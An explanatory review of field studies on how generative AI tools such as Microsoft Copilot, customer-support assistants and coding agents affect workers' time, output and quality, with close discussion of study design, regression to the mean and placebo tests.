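| Outcome | Average before the trial | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
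| Email threads replied to per week | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 hours | 5 minutes more (not significant) | 11 minutes more (not significant) |
| Time in Word per week | 1.6 hours | 7 minutes more (not significant) | 14 minutes more (not significant) |
| Time from creating a document to finishing it | 187 hours | 5 hours less (not significant) | 10 hours less (not significant) |
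| The same, for documents with several contributors | 288 hours | 42 hours less | 73 hours less |

Access to Copilot cut the time people spent on email by 11% but barely changed how many threads they replied to. The saving appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial. It came to 1.3 hours a week, or about 3% of a 40-hour week.

The records don't show whether people used that time to get more done. People with access gained 1.4 hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, but spending less time on email could explain that gain. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, estimate that generative AI reduces working time by 3.8%, but they find almost no correlation between the time people save and changes in their output, and conclude that workers take most of the gain as leisure on the job. If the office workers in Microsoft's trial did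 the same, the 1.3 hours made their jobs more pleasant without making the firms more productive.

The result for meetings is surprising because people used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program. The 95% interval for the effect of access runs from about half a minute less to 10 minutes more meeting time per week, which rules out any meaningful reduction in the average.

Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a Copilot licence. The effects weren't clearly different for people with more such colleagues, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average, so the trial couldn't test what happens when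 a whole team gets Copilot.

### From one document to a working week

Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for a short writing task by about 40%. In the office trial, documents took about 3% less time to finish with access and 5% less with regular use, but neither change was statistically significant. Documents with only one author, which most resemble the assigned writing tasks, took almost exactly as long as before.

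These percentages measure different things. The writing experiment timed people while they worked, but the office trial counted every hour between creating a document and finishing it, including nights, weekends and time spent waiting for a colleague. A document took almost eight days on average. Regular Word users spent 1.63 hours a week in the program and finished 0.76 documents of their own, or roughly two hours in Word per finished document. If AI cut those two hours by 40%, it would save about 50 minutes, which is less than 0.5% of eight days and too small a change for the trial to detect.

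Faster typing therefore can't be the main reason regular Copilot users finished documents with several contributors three days (25%) sooner. Copilot may have helped people keep track of colleagues' edits and respond sooner, as Dillon and colleagues suggest.

Time in Word is a better comparison with the writing experiment, and it shows how quickly a large saving shrinks:

- Regular Word users spent 1.63 hours a week in the program, which is 4% of a 40-hour week.
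- A 40% saving on all of that time would be 39 minutes, or 1.6% of the week.
- In the last two months of the trial, about 37% of people with access used Copilot in a given week. If only they saved the 39 minutes, the average saving would be 14 minutes, or 0.6% of the week.

Even this is a high estimate, because fewer people used Copilot in Word than in Outlook or Teams, and people spend some of their time in Word reading. They may also write more when writing is faster. The estimated change in Word time has a 95% interval from 5 minutes less to 18 minutes more, so the trial shows no sign of a 14-minute saving. But the trial could easily have missed a 40% saving among the few people who used Copilot to write.

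Workers saved more total time on email than on documents, mainly because they spent 11.7 hours a week on email. For most office workers, an assistant that cuts email time by a tenth saves more time than one that cuts document time by nearly half.

### Who counts as a user

The estimate that regular Copilot use cuts time spent on email by 3.6 hours a week is probably too high. The calculation divides the effect of access by the increase in the share of regular users, about 36 percentage points. It is correct only if people who used Copilot less often saved no time, but about 90% of people with access used it at least once.

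Suppose 36 out of 100 people with access are regular users who each save 2.5 hours a week, another 54 use it occasionally and save 0.7 hours each, and the other 10 never use it. The average saving is 1.28 hours. Dividing that by 0.36, the share of regular users, gives 3.6 hours, which is more than the 2.5 hours they actually saved because the calculation includes the occasional users' savings.

Across versions of the study, the estimated effect of using the tool ranges from 2 to 3.6 hours a week, while the effect of having access has stayed at 1.3 to 1.4. An earlier version by Dillon and colleagues, with 6,000 workers, put the effect of use at 3 hours and the effect of access at 1.4. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, the version updated in 2026 counts 80% of people with access as users in the second half of the trial and estimates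 that they saved about two hours. The effect of access is again 1.4 hours.

The reported effect can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe, Peng and Cambon on 6,000 workers at 56 of the firms, found that users spent half an hour less reading email each week. This figure covers only reading, so it doesn't contradict the larger savings on all email work.

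Cui and colleagues defined users in nearly the opposite way, counting developers from the first time they tried GitHub Copilot, even if they later gave it up. Their users therefore include people who had stopped benefiting, so the 26% may understate the gain for developers who kept using it. Because the two studies measure the effect of use on different kinds of user, their estimates of the effect of access are easier to compare.

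### Newer tools and control groups that already use AI

All of these trials tested tools from 2022 to 2024, and none gave people a coding agent. An agent can do more of a task without help, so uptake and the gain per user could both be higher today.

A new trial would also need a control group that doesn't already use AI. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that people in both groups may have used ChatGPT, so their trial measured what Copilot added to the tools people already had. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that fewer than half of workers in most occupations use generative AI, so many employers could still find staff who don't. But if 80% of people with a licence use AI and 40% of the control group use it anyway, the gap in uptake is again only 40 points, and a 20% gain among users appears as an 8% difference between the groups.

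## Customer support rollouts and the role of expertise

Most developers in the company trials completed no pull requests in a typical week, which made any effect of AI hard to detect. Customer support staff, by contrast, finish about two cases an hour, and their employer's software records how long each case took and often how the customer rated it. The cases also resemble one another. At the firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, half of all chats were about payroll and taxes or account access, and 16 topics covered more than 90%. The firm gave each chat to whoever was free, so staff couldn't pick the easy ones.

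With millions of such records, researchers can also compare AI's effect on beginners and experts, which may help explain why other studies disagree.

### The rollout at a software company

The firm sells business software to small and medium-sized American companies, and most of its support staff worked in the Philippines. Chats about customers' technical problems lasted about 40 minutes on average, and staff spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

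The assistant monitored each chat and showed the worker suggested replies and links to the firm's technical documents. The worker could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. A separate AI company built the assistant by training GPT-3 further on past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker had solved the problem. The company gave extra weight to chats by the best staff. The assistant made no suggestions on topics with too little data.

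Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each worker had to attend a three-hour online session before getting access, and only two people ran these sessions, alongside their other duties. Members of the same team therefore got access at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Of the 5,172 workers, 1,636 used the assistant during the period studied.

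In a simple comparison that allows only for the month and the location, people with access resolved 0.47 more issues an hour, a gain of 24%. But managers had tended to choose people who were already better at the job. Before getting access, these workers resolved 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each worker with their own earlier results, and also allowed for the improvement that normally comes with time in the job. The gain fell to 0.30 issues an hour, which is the 15% in their headline result. (In a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average at 14% and the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%.)

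The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady. Chats became 8.5% shorter. Average customer satisfaction didn't change, but customers asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often.

### Beginners gained most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their performance before they got AI, measured by speed, the share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction. With AI, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. The top fifth handled slightly more chats an hour but solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

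Time in the job made a similar difference. Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour with AI, while those with more than a year's service gained nothing. New staff without AI resolved about 1.8 issues an hour at first and took 8 to 10 months to reach 2.5. Those who had the assistant from the start reached that rate in two months. Skill and length of service seem to matter separately, because the researchers adjusted for each when they measured the other.

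Ranking people by recent performance can create a false pattern, though. Some people are in the bottom fifth because they have had a few bad months, and they would probably improve without any help. Some at the top have been lucky and will slip back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this effect, called regression to the mean, by plotting the output of the bottom, middle and top thirds, and found that all three rose after adoption. If luck had produced the result, the top third's output should have fallen. The check covered only issues resolved per hour, so regression to the mean could still explain part of the small decline in quality among the best workers.

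### Did the assistant spread the best workers' methods?

The best support staff ask more questions before they offer a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Such habits are hard to write down as rules, but a model trained on these workers' chats can imitate them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that weaker workers picked up these habits from the AI assistant's suggestions, while the best workers mostly saw suggestions that matched what they already did.

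This explanation fits the finding that workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month gained about 10%, while those who followed the most gained close to 25%. But workers chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who expected to benefit may have followed it more.

The similarity between chats by low-skilled and high-skilled workers also rose with AI, from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The low-skilled workers changed their wording more. Some convergence would have happened even if nobody had learned anything, because both groups were sending text from the same model.

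The best evidence of learning comes from periods when the system crashed. Workers who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster without its suggestions than they had before they got it. Those who had often ignored its suggestions showed no improvement. However, crashes were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, and the problems that customers brought during a crash may have been unusual.

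Better English may also have contributed. The assistant made workers' messages more fluent, especially in the Philippines, and clearer messages can shorten a chat even if the worker is no better at diagnosing problems.

New staff can benefit from AI that they never use themselves. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a European financial company whose trainers had based their feedback on three calls per worker. Software (not generative AI) then classified every call, which gave the trainers of two of the five teams much more information. Calls became about 10% shorter overall, 17% shorter for newer staff and 7% shorter for long-serving staff. The time saved by newer staff came mainly from shorter holds while they looked for help. With so few teams, an unrelated change in one could have distorted the result.

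Fouarge and colleagues found no increase in the average number of calls each person handled per day, because staff can only answer the calls that come in. Even in support work, saving time increases output only if more work is waiting.

### What remains uncertain without random assignment

Managers at the software company decided who got the assistant and when. If they favoured people who were about to improve anyway, the 15% estimate is too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by replacing each worker's own start date with the date the assistant first reached their team. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour, or about 28%. This increase doesn't suggest that favouritism inflated the original figure, but an estimate that nearly doubles under a reasonable change of method is less certain than its standard error implies.

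In August 2020, before the rollout, the firm ran a small randomized trial with about 50 workers. The researchers couldn't find out who had been in the control group, so they compared the workers who got AI with all the workers who didn't. The results were similar to those of the rollout, but this comparison loses most of the benefit of randomization.

### Later trials in customer service

*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) studied a company whose support staff got access to AI suggestions on different dates, and checked that the timing was random. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the experiment covered 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations. Workers with AI replied 22% faster, and the estimate for someone brand new to the job was about 70%. These figures measure the wait for a reply, not the time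 to solve a problem, so we can't convert them into issues resolved per hour. The mood of customers with repeat complaints barely improved, because a well-written message doesn't fix a recurring delivery problem.

A much larger trial found smaller effects. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed an experiment from early 2024 with 5,940 support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A randomly chosen half could see an AI assistant's diagnosis of the customer's problem and its proposed solution. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but shortened chats by only 1.1%. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

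The Taobao workers had been in the job for only four months on average, so inexperience alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. Their gain was small partly because they used the assistant's suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. Using it in every chat would shorten chats by an estimated 4.1%, still less than half the 8.5% reduction at the software company.

The assistant also had less to do at Taobao. Identifying the problem took 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat, so a 7.9% saving at this stage comes to about three seconds. At the software company, diagnosis took most of a 40-minute chat. Taobao's workers already had a searchable library of standard replies, and the assistant couldn't offer customers anything the platform's rules didn't allow.

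Ni and colleagues also report that the effect differed by skill. Access to AI raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. The researchers suggest that the best workers switched between chats more often when they had AI and so kept customers waiting.

Regression to the mean probably exaggerates these two figures. Among workers with AI, the average rating rose by 0.80 points in the bottom fifth and fell by 0.16 in the top fifth. If the reported effects compare people within the same fifth, the bottom fifth of the control group must have hardly changed, and its top fifth must have improved by about 0.12 points. But we would expect very low ratings to rise and very high ratings to fall, even without AI. The numbers make more sense if the analysis compared each fifth with the whole control group. That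 comparison would count an ordinary recovery from a bad month as an effect of AI.

The estimated effects of using the assistant are even harder to believe. They imply that using it in every chat would lift the weakest workers from 2.2 to 4.3 out of 5, above the 4.0 that the best workers scored without it. The average effects, which compare the two randomized groups as a whole, don't have this problem.

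*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Taobao trial, from August 2024, in which AI answered some customers itself while a worker supervised. Only about 6% of chats were simple enough for this. These chats were 16.8% shorter on average, but their ratings were 0.41 points lower. Workers with AI gave more attention to the remaining chats, which earned slightly higher ratings than the control group's. Across all chats, the average length fell by 3.2%, and quality did not change significantly.

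When the AI finished a chat without help, customers rated the chat 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a person, but they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Whether quality fell therefore depends on whether one measures it by ratings or by solved problems.

| Study | Who decided when staff got AI | Change in speed | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Managers | Chats 8.5% shorter, 15% more issues resolved per hour | New and low-skilled staff |
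| Fouarge and colleagues | The company, team by team | Calls about 10% shorter | New staff |
| Zhang and Narayandas | Chance | Replies 22% faster | New staff |
| Ni and colleagues | Chance | Chats 1.1% shorter | Low-rated staff, probably exaggerated |
| Wang and colleagues | Chance | Chats 3.2% shorter | Not compared |

Like the original study, the later ones found that AI speeds up support work and that newer staff usually gain the most, but they don't support treating 15% as typical.

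### Four meanings of expertise

An "expert" in these studies can be someone who has spent years in the job, is unusually good at it, knows the particular material well, or has a lot of practice with AI. A developer can fit all four descriptions, or be highly skilled but new to a project.

| Meaning | Evidence | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the job | Three of the support studies | Newer staff |
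| Skill | Software company's support staff | Weaker performers |
| Skill | Kenyan business owners, described below | Stronger performers |
| Familiarity with the material | Support topics that a worker saw rarely or often | People dealing with unfamiliar topics |
| Practice with AI | Kenyan owners who already used ChatGPT every week | No detectable difference |

The same worker may be familiar with the topic of one chat but not the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI shortened chats by 15% on the topics a worker had seen least and by 10% on those they had seen most, after adjusting for how common each topic was overall. The adjustment is necessary because the assistant also had less data on rare topics. Without it, the largest saving, 14%, was on moderately rare problems, where the assistant had enough data to help and most workers had little experience.

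Practice with AI seems to matter little for a tool that shows its suggestions automatically. At the software company, workers followed more suggestions over time, but their gains stopped growing after the second month. Practice may matter more with a coding agent, because the user has to decide what to ask for and how to check the result.

### Business advice in Kenya and a test of education

Otis, Clarke and colleagues found a very different pattern in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023, they gave a random half of 640 Kenyan business owners a GPT-4-based assistant that gave advice over WhatsApp. One coffee vendor asked how to refuse credit politely, and a small hotel's owner asked how to attract more customers.

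Otis and colleagues found that, on average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit (p = 0.32). But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The gain is less certain than the loss (p = 0.07), but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners acted on. In a 2024 version of the paper, they had instead pointed to the weaker owners asking harder questions, so the explanation is less certain than the result.

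A simple example shows how the same advice could help some people and hurt others. Suppose the assistant suggests five ideas, three of which would lower profit by 10% and two of which would raise it by 15%. An owner who picks one at random breaks even on average:

(3 × −10% + 2 × 15%) ÷ 5 = 0

An owner who can spot the good ideas gains 15%. One who picks the easiest idea, such as cutting prices, may lose 10%.

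Support workers usually discover bad AI advice sooner than shop owners do. If a suggested fix for a login fault is wrong, the worker usually learns this from the customer's next message and can try something else, whereas a shop owner may need months to notice that a price cut was a mistake.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, tested people with very different schooling on one general business problem. They recruited 1,174 adults online and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Without AI, people with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, both groups did better and the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller.

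The education gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had improved the work of less educated people without making them equally capable on their own. Some support workers kept part of their gain when the assistant crashed, but they had used it for months rather than for a single task.

The gap may have narrowed in this experiment and widened in Kenya because the tasks differed. Cruces and colleagues gave everyone the same defined problem, and a chatbot can supply most of a good answer to it. The Kenyan owners had to choose which of many suggestions to follow and then carry them out in a real business. The participants, tools and outcomes also differed, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

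### Can expertise explain the developer slowdown?

Expertise can explain part of the gap between the support workers' 15% gain and the slowdown in METR's first trial. If the software company had employed only its most skilled or longest-serving staff, its average gain would have been close to zero. Support centres always have many beginners because, by industry estimates, about 60% of staff leave each year, whereas METR's trial had only experienced contributors.

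But expertise doesn't fully explain the developers' slowdown. The best support workers resolved about as many issues an hour with AI as without it, whereas the developers' output per hour fell by an estimated 16%. The confidence interval for the slowdown begins at only 2% more time, so the part that expertise leaves unexplained could be small, but it could also be larger than 16%.

Differences between the tools may explain the rest of the disagreement. A support worker can ignore a bad suggestion in a few seconds, but a developer could lose many minutes to a failed prompt. The support assistant was also trained on the firm's own chats, while the coding tools lacked the projects' unwritten knowledge. These differences would matter even if both groups had equal expertise.

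The evidence that expertise reduces the benefit of AI is most consistent for familiarity with the material. AI helped support workers less on topics they knew well, and it slowed the developers more on tasks they knew well. The larger estimated gains for junior developers at Microsoft also fit this pattern, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

To separate the effect of expertise from the effects of the task and the tool, researchers would need to give newcomers and long-standing contributors similar tasks on the same project, with the same AI, and randomly decide for each task whether they could use it. They would also have to check the finished code carefully. Newcomers might look faster with AI only because they accept code that an experienced contributor would reject, much as some Kenyan owners acted on advice that lost them money.

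## Developers tracked before and after they adopted AI

A randomized comparison of newcomers and long-standing contributors would take months to arrange, and the tools could change before it ended. It is quicker to use GitHub's records, which show what millions of developers did each week, often for years before they had AI and for months afterwards. But developers decide whether and when to adopt a tool, so selection effects can distort the results.

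Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 or coding agents in 2025. Some agents were interactive and edited files while the developer watched. Others were autonomous and worked alone on a task the developer assigned, then submitted a pull request.

### Matching each adopter with someone from a year earlier

Microsoft supplied the dates on which people subscribed to Copilot or first used it. For other tools, the researchers looked for signs of use in public projects. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so they used the date of a developer's first commit to such a file as the adoption date.

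They then looked for comparison developers among over two million people who had never visibly adopted any of the tools. For someone who adopted Claude Code on 10 June 2025, they chose a developer who had opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made a similar number of commits in the previous 11 weeks. They measured each person's weekly output relative to that person's own average over the 11 weeks, and subtracted the comparison developer's change from the adopter's.

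A comparison group from 2025 might have contained many unnoticed AI users. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a search for traces of coding agents in 129,134 GitHub projects, estimated adoption at 16% to 23%. Developers who did avoid AI in 2025 may have been unusual. If they were losing interest in programming, for instance, adopters would have looked more productive by comparison. Using comparison data from exactly one year earlier reduces both problems and accounts for holidays and other seasonal changes.

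The estimates also include the effects of anything else that changed between the two years. If developers in general increased their output more during 2025 than during 2024, the difference would look like an effect of AI. Many of the comparison developers probably used chatbots or autocomplete in 2024, so the results for agents measure what agents added to those tools.

The study also covers only public projects. According to GitHub's internal data for November 2025, 24% of the people who used autonomous agents could be identified from public traces, and 73% of those people's agent use was public. The typical adopter had made only two or three public commits a week before using agents, so the study may often have measured side projects rather than people's main jobs.

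### Busy periods and two placebo tests

Developers are more likely to adopt a coding tool in a busy period, and Demirer and colleagues call the resulting distortion activity bias. Their matching removes some of it, because the comparison developer was also active on the chosen date. But opening a pull request may be a weaker sign of a busy period ahead than adopting a new tool.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI to see how much bias remained. One was GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. The other was Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run so that it behaves the same way on any computer. Docker users leave a file in their project, much as Claude Code users do.

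In the week of adoption, commits rose by 259% among developers who adopted interactive agents, but they also rose by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker, which are not AI tools. The first-week jump is therefore almost no evidence of AI's effect, so the researchers prefer the results for weeks 21 to 30. The table gives these later results as percentage changes, with standard errors in brackets.

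| Outcome per week | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | GitHub Pro | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228 (18) | +741 (19) | +658 (75) | +179 (81) | +183 (31) |
| Files changed | +51 (5) | +187 (4) | +52 (4) | +26 (16) | +68 (6) |
| Commits | +36 (3) | +109 (3) | +34 (2) | +14 (11) | +23 (4) |
| Pull requests | +11 (3) | +65 (2) | +72 (6) | −23 (15) | +22 (4) |
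| Projects worked on | +14 (2) | +26 (1) | +14 (0.4) | +4 (6) | +4 (2) |
| Releases | +10 (4) | +20 (3) | Not measured | +8 (15) | +12 (5) |

Docker may itself help people work, so Demirer and colleagues treat its 23% estimate as an upper limit on the remaining activity bias in commits. Subtracting it still leaves a gain of 86% for interactive agents. The limit would be too low if the projects people start when they adopt agents are longer than those they start when they adopt Docker.

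The placebo tests give much less support to the autocomplete estimate. Subtracting Docker's 23% from it leaves only 13%, and Docker's estimated effects on files, pull requests and releases are larger than those of autocomplete. The GitHub Pro estimate isn't statistically significant, but it is based on fewer than 1,200 subscribers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7% fewer commits to 36% more, so the test can't rule out a bias as large as the autocomplete estimate.

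### Comparing three generations of tools

The study's headline figures are cumulative. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three tools, including autonomous agents. These are rounded sums of the commit figures in the table (36 + 109 = 145, and 145 + 34 = 179).

No single group of developers went through all three steps. The autocomplete adopters of 2022 had averaged about 18 commits a week, and the agent adopters of 2025 had averaged about 6. Adding the percentages also assumes each gain is relative to the same starting point. If the agent adopters already had the full benefit of autocomplete, the gains should multiply, which gives 1.36 × (1 + 1.09 + 0.34) = 3.3 times the original commits, or 230% more. If agents mostly replaced autocomplete, the sum of 180% is too high.

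The 34% figure for autonomous agents has no comparison group. It is all commits in the agents' own pull requests, of which there were none before adoption, as a share of the developer's earlier output. The researchers attribute any change in the developer's remaining commits to interactive agents, because developers who adopted autonomous agents also used interactive ones about five times as much as before.

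Results varied widely between agents. Commits rose by 199% among Claude Code adopters, 94% among Codex adopters and 43% among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent, which is close to the 36% for autocomplete. Claude Code runs mainly from a command line, so it may have attracted developers who were more skilled and would have gained more from any agent. The study can't separate the quality of the tools from differences between their users.

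Following one group over time avoids that problem. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the estimated gain stabilized in mid-2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early autocomplete users showed no such rise while their model stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, explain most of the growth in the effect of agents. They also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that people sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages a week after new models came out in late 2025.

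### What the average percentage hides

The average of developers' individual percentage gains can be far higher than the growth in their total output. In the earlier example, the average gain was 55%, but combined commits rose by only 11%. The study's results for more and less active developers show how much this difference matters in practice.

| Agent adopters | Average commits a week before | Gain with interactive agents | Extra commits a week |
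|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Next quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Next quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

Four developers, one from each row, would together have gone from 26.8 commits a week to 45.5, a gain of 70%. This is well below the 109% average because the most active quarter made 77% of all the commits and had a below-average percentage gain.

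Even 70% may be too high. The researchers also estimated the gain in number of commits for each tenth of developers, then converted it to a percentage. This method gave a gain of only 12% for the most active tenth, and 25% and 36% for the next two tenths. If the most active quarter gained 20% rather than 62%, the combined gain would be about 37%. The researchers capped extreme values before both calculations, which may have lowered the second set of estimates most for the busiest developers. Both figures correctly describe the average adopter, but an employer who wants to know how much more code a whole department will write needs the combined gain.

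Docker's 23% is partly a product of the same averaging. Measured in numbers of commits, Docker adopters gained nothing on average.

### Why more code led to few extra releases

With interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The pass-through from commits to releases, meaning the share of the gain in commits that reached releases, was about 19%. Pass-through varied by tool: Claude Code adopters had 29% more releases, but Codex adopters had almost exactly as many as before despite making nearly twice as many commits.

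Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to publish. Twice as much code doesn't give twice as many finished features if the same person still has to check all of it. The model expresses this as:

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

A is the factor by which output rises at one stage. G is the factor by which output then rises at the next stage if people do the same amount of work there as before. θ measures how much a stage depends on the one before it. For small changes, a 1% rise in output at the earlier stage raises output at the next by θ%.

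σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can make up for a shortage of human work. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At 1 or above, unlimited code could in principle produce unlimited software.

The researchers estimated θ and σ from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts this factor for files:

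G = [0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.54

The measured factor was 1.51. Putting 1.54 back into the formula as A gives the prediction for commits, and repeating this with each new result gives the remaining predictions, up to releases. The table shows the same steps for interactive agents, starting from their 741% increase in lines.

| Percentage gain | Autocomplete, model | Autocomplete, measured | Interactive agents, model | Interactive agents, measured |
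|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 54 | 51 | 58 | 187 |
| Commits | 30 | 36 | 32 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 19 | 11 | 20 | 65 |
| Projects | 13 | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 9 | 10 | 9 | 20 |

With an elasticity of 0.25, a tool that wrote unlimited code and did nothing else would raise releases by only 9%. Interactive agents did better than the model predicts at every stage, which suggests they also help with later work, such as summarising changes for reviewers. If future agents take over more of the reviewing, the gap between gains in code and gains in releases could narrow.

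The elasticity is much less certain than the shrinkage. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised and don't claim to have identified the real production process. They assume that θ and σ are the same at every stage and that people don't move their time from writing to reviewing. They also fitted the model to the autocomplete results, where the placebo tests were least reassuring. Developers who adopted Docker, which doesn't write code, show a similar pattern, from 183% more lines to 12% more releases. Some of the shrinkage attributed to human bottlenecks may therefore come from how the study measures output.

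Releases are a particularly blunt measure. For each week, the study counts how many of the projects a developer worked on in the previous 12 weeks published a release, no matter who on the project published it. If a team that releases once a month starts putting twice as many features into each version, the count stays the same. One contributor's new agent may also have little effect on a large project's release schedule.

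Other features of the measure could exaggerate the effect. Adopters worked on about a quarter more projects, which could increase releases even if no project shipped faster. If we also subtract Docker's 12% as a limit on activity bias, the gain from interactive agents falls to 8%, with a confidence interval from about −3% to 18%. The study is therefore better evidence that agents increased coding than that they increased finished software.

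### Do the autocomplete results agree with the company trials?

Demirer and colleagues say that their autocomplete estimate is consistent with the three company trials of Copilot. The headline figures look similar, but their 36% is for commits and the trials' 26% is for completed pull requests. The results are less similar when compared on the same measure.

| Outcome | Public GitHub records | Company trials | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
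|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +35.9% (2.9) | +13.6% (10.0) | 22 points higher | 10 points |
| Pull requests | +11.0% (2.7) | +26.1% (10.3) | 15 points lower | 11 points |

If the true effects were equal, a gap in commits as large as this would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the gap in pull requests about 16% of the time. The two methods therefore probably disagree on commits, while the trials were too imprecise to show a disagreement on pull requests.

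Averaging percentages may explain part of the gap. The autocomplete adopters made about 3.5 more commits a week than their previous average of 17.8. That is a 20% increase in total commits, well within the margin of error of the trials by Cui and colleagues. The populations also differed, since the public records cover people who chose to subscribe to Copilot and the trials cover employees whose companies offered it to them.

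The public records and the company trials are harder to reconcile on how the gain varies by outcome. In the public records, the gain is smaller for pull requests than for commits, as the weak-link model predicts, but in the company trials the estimated gain was larger for pull requests. The trials' margins of error are wide enough to be consistent with either pattern, so the trials can't confirm that the gain from autocomplete shrinks between commits and pull requests.

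### A much smaller estimate from AI-written Python

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated how much of each developer's code AI had written, rather than when the developer adopted a tool. They analysed over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of the functions (self-contained blocks of code) that Americans contributed in the programming language Python, and that this raised output by 3.6%.

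To recognise AI-written code, the researchers trained a classifier on pairs of functions that do the same thing. For each pair, one language model described a human-written function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. Given a human-written function and an AI-written one, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to come from AI about 96% of the time. The researchers then compared each developer's output in quarters with more AI-written code to their output in quarters with less.

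In an earlier draft, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) put the gain at 2.4% and reported a placebo test. The classifier mislabelled some functions written before AI coding tools existed as AI-written, but these errors didn't predict a developer's output. This makes it less likely that productive developers simply write in a style that resembles AI. The test doesn't remove activity bias, because developers may turn to AI in busy quarters. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't ideal for establishing cause and effect.

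The 3.6% applies to people who wrote most of their code themselves. If the effect grows in proportion to AI's share, a developer whose code came entirely from AI would produce about 12% more, still well below the 36% for autocomplete adopters. Classifier errors probably pull the estimate towards zero, and the draft's data end in 2024, before coding agents became common. The study therefore doesn't contradict the much larger estimates for agents.

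Its results on experience are the opposite of those from customer support, where new staff gained most. Corvinus University, where Wachs works, reports that experienced developers made 6.2% more commits and newer ones had no meaningful gain, even though AI wrote 37% of the newer developers' code and 27% of the experienced developers'. The draft measures experience by years on GitHub, so a professional who only recently opened an account could count as new. If the difference is real, experienced developers may be better at telling which AI-written code is worth keeping, much as the stronger Kenyan business owners seem to have picked better advice.

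Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers. This is compatible with larger gains among experienced developers, because a veteran who commits once a month is both experienced and inactive.

### New apps without more users

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces because more releases would matter little to the public if nobody used the software. They did not link these products to individual developers.

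- Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026.
- Google's Play Store had been in decline, from over 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025. It then recovered to about 60,000.
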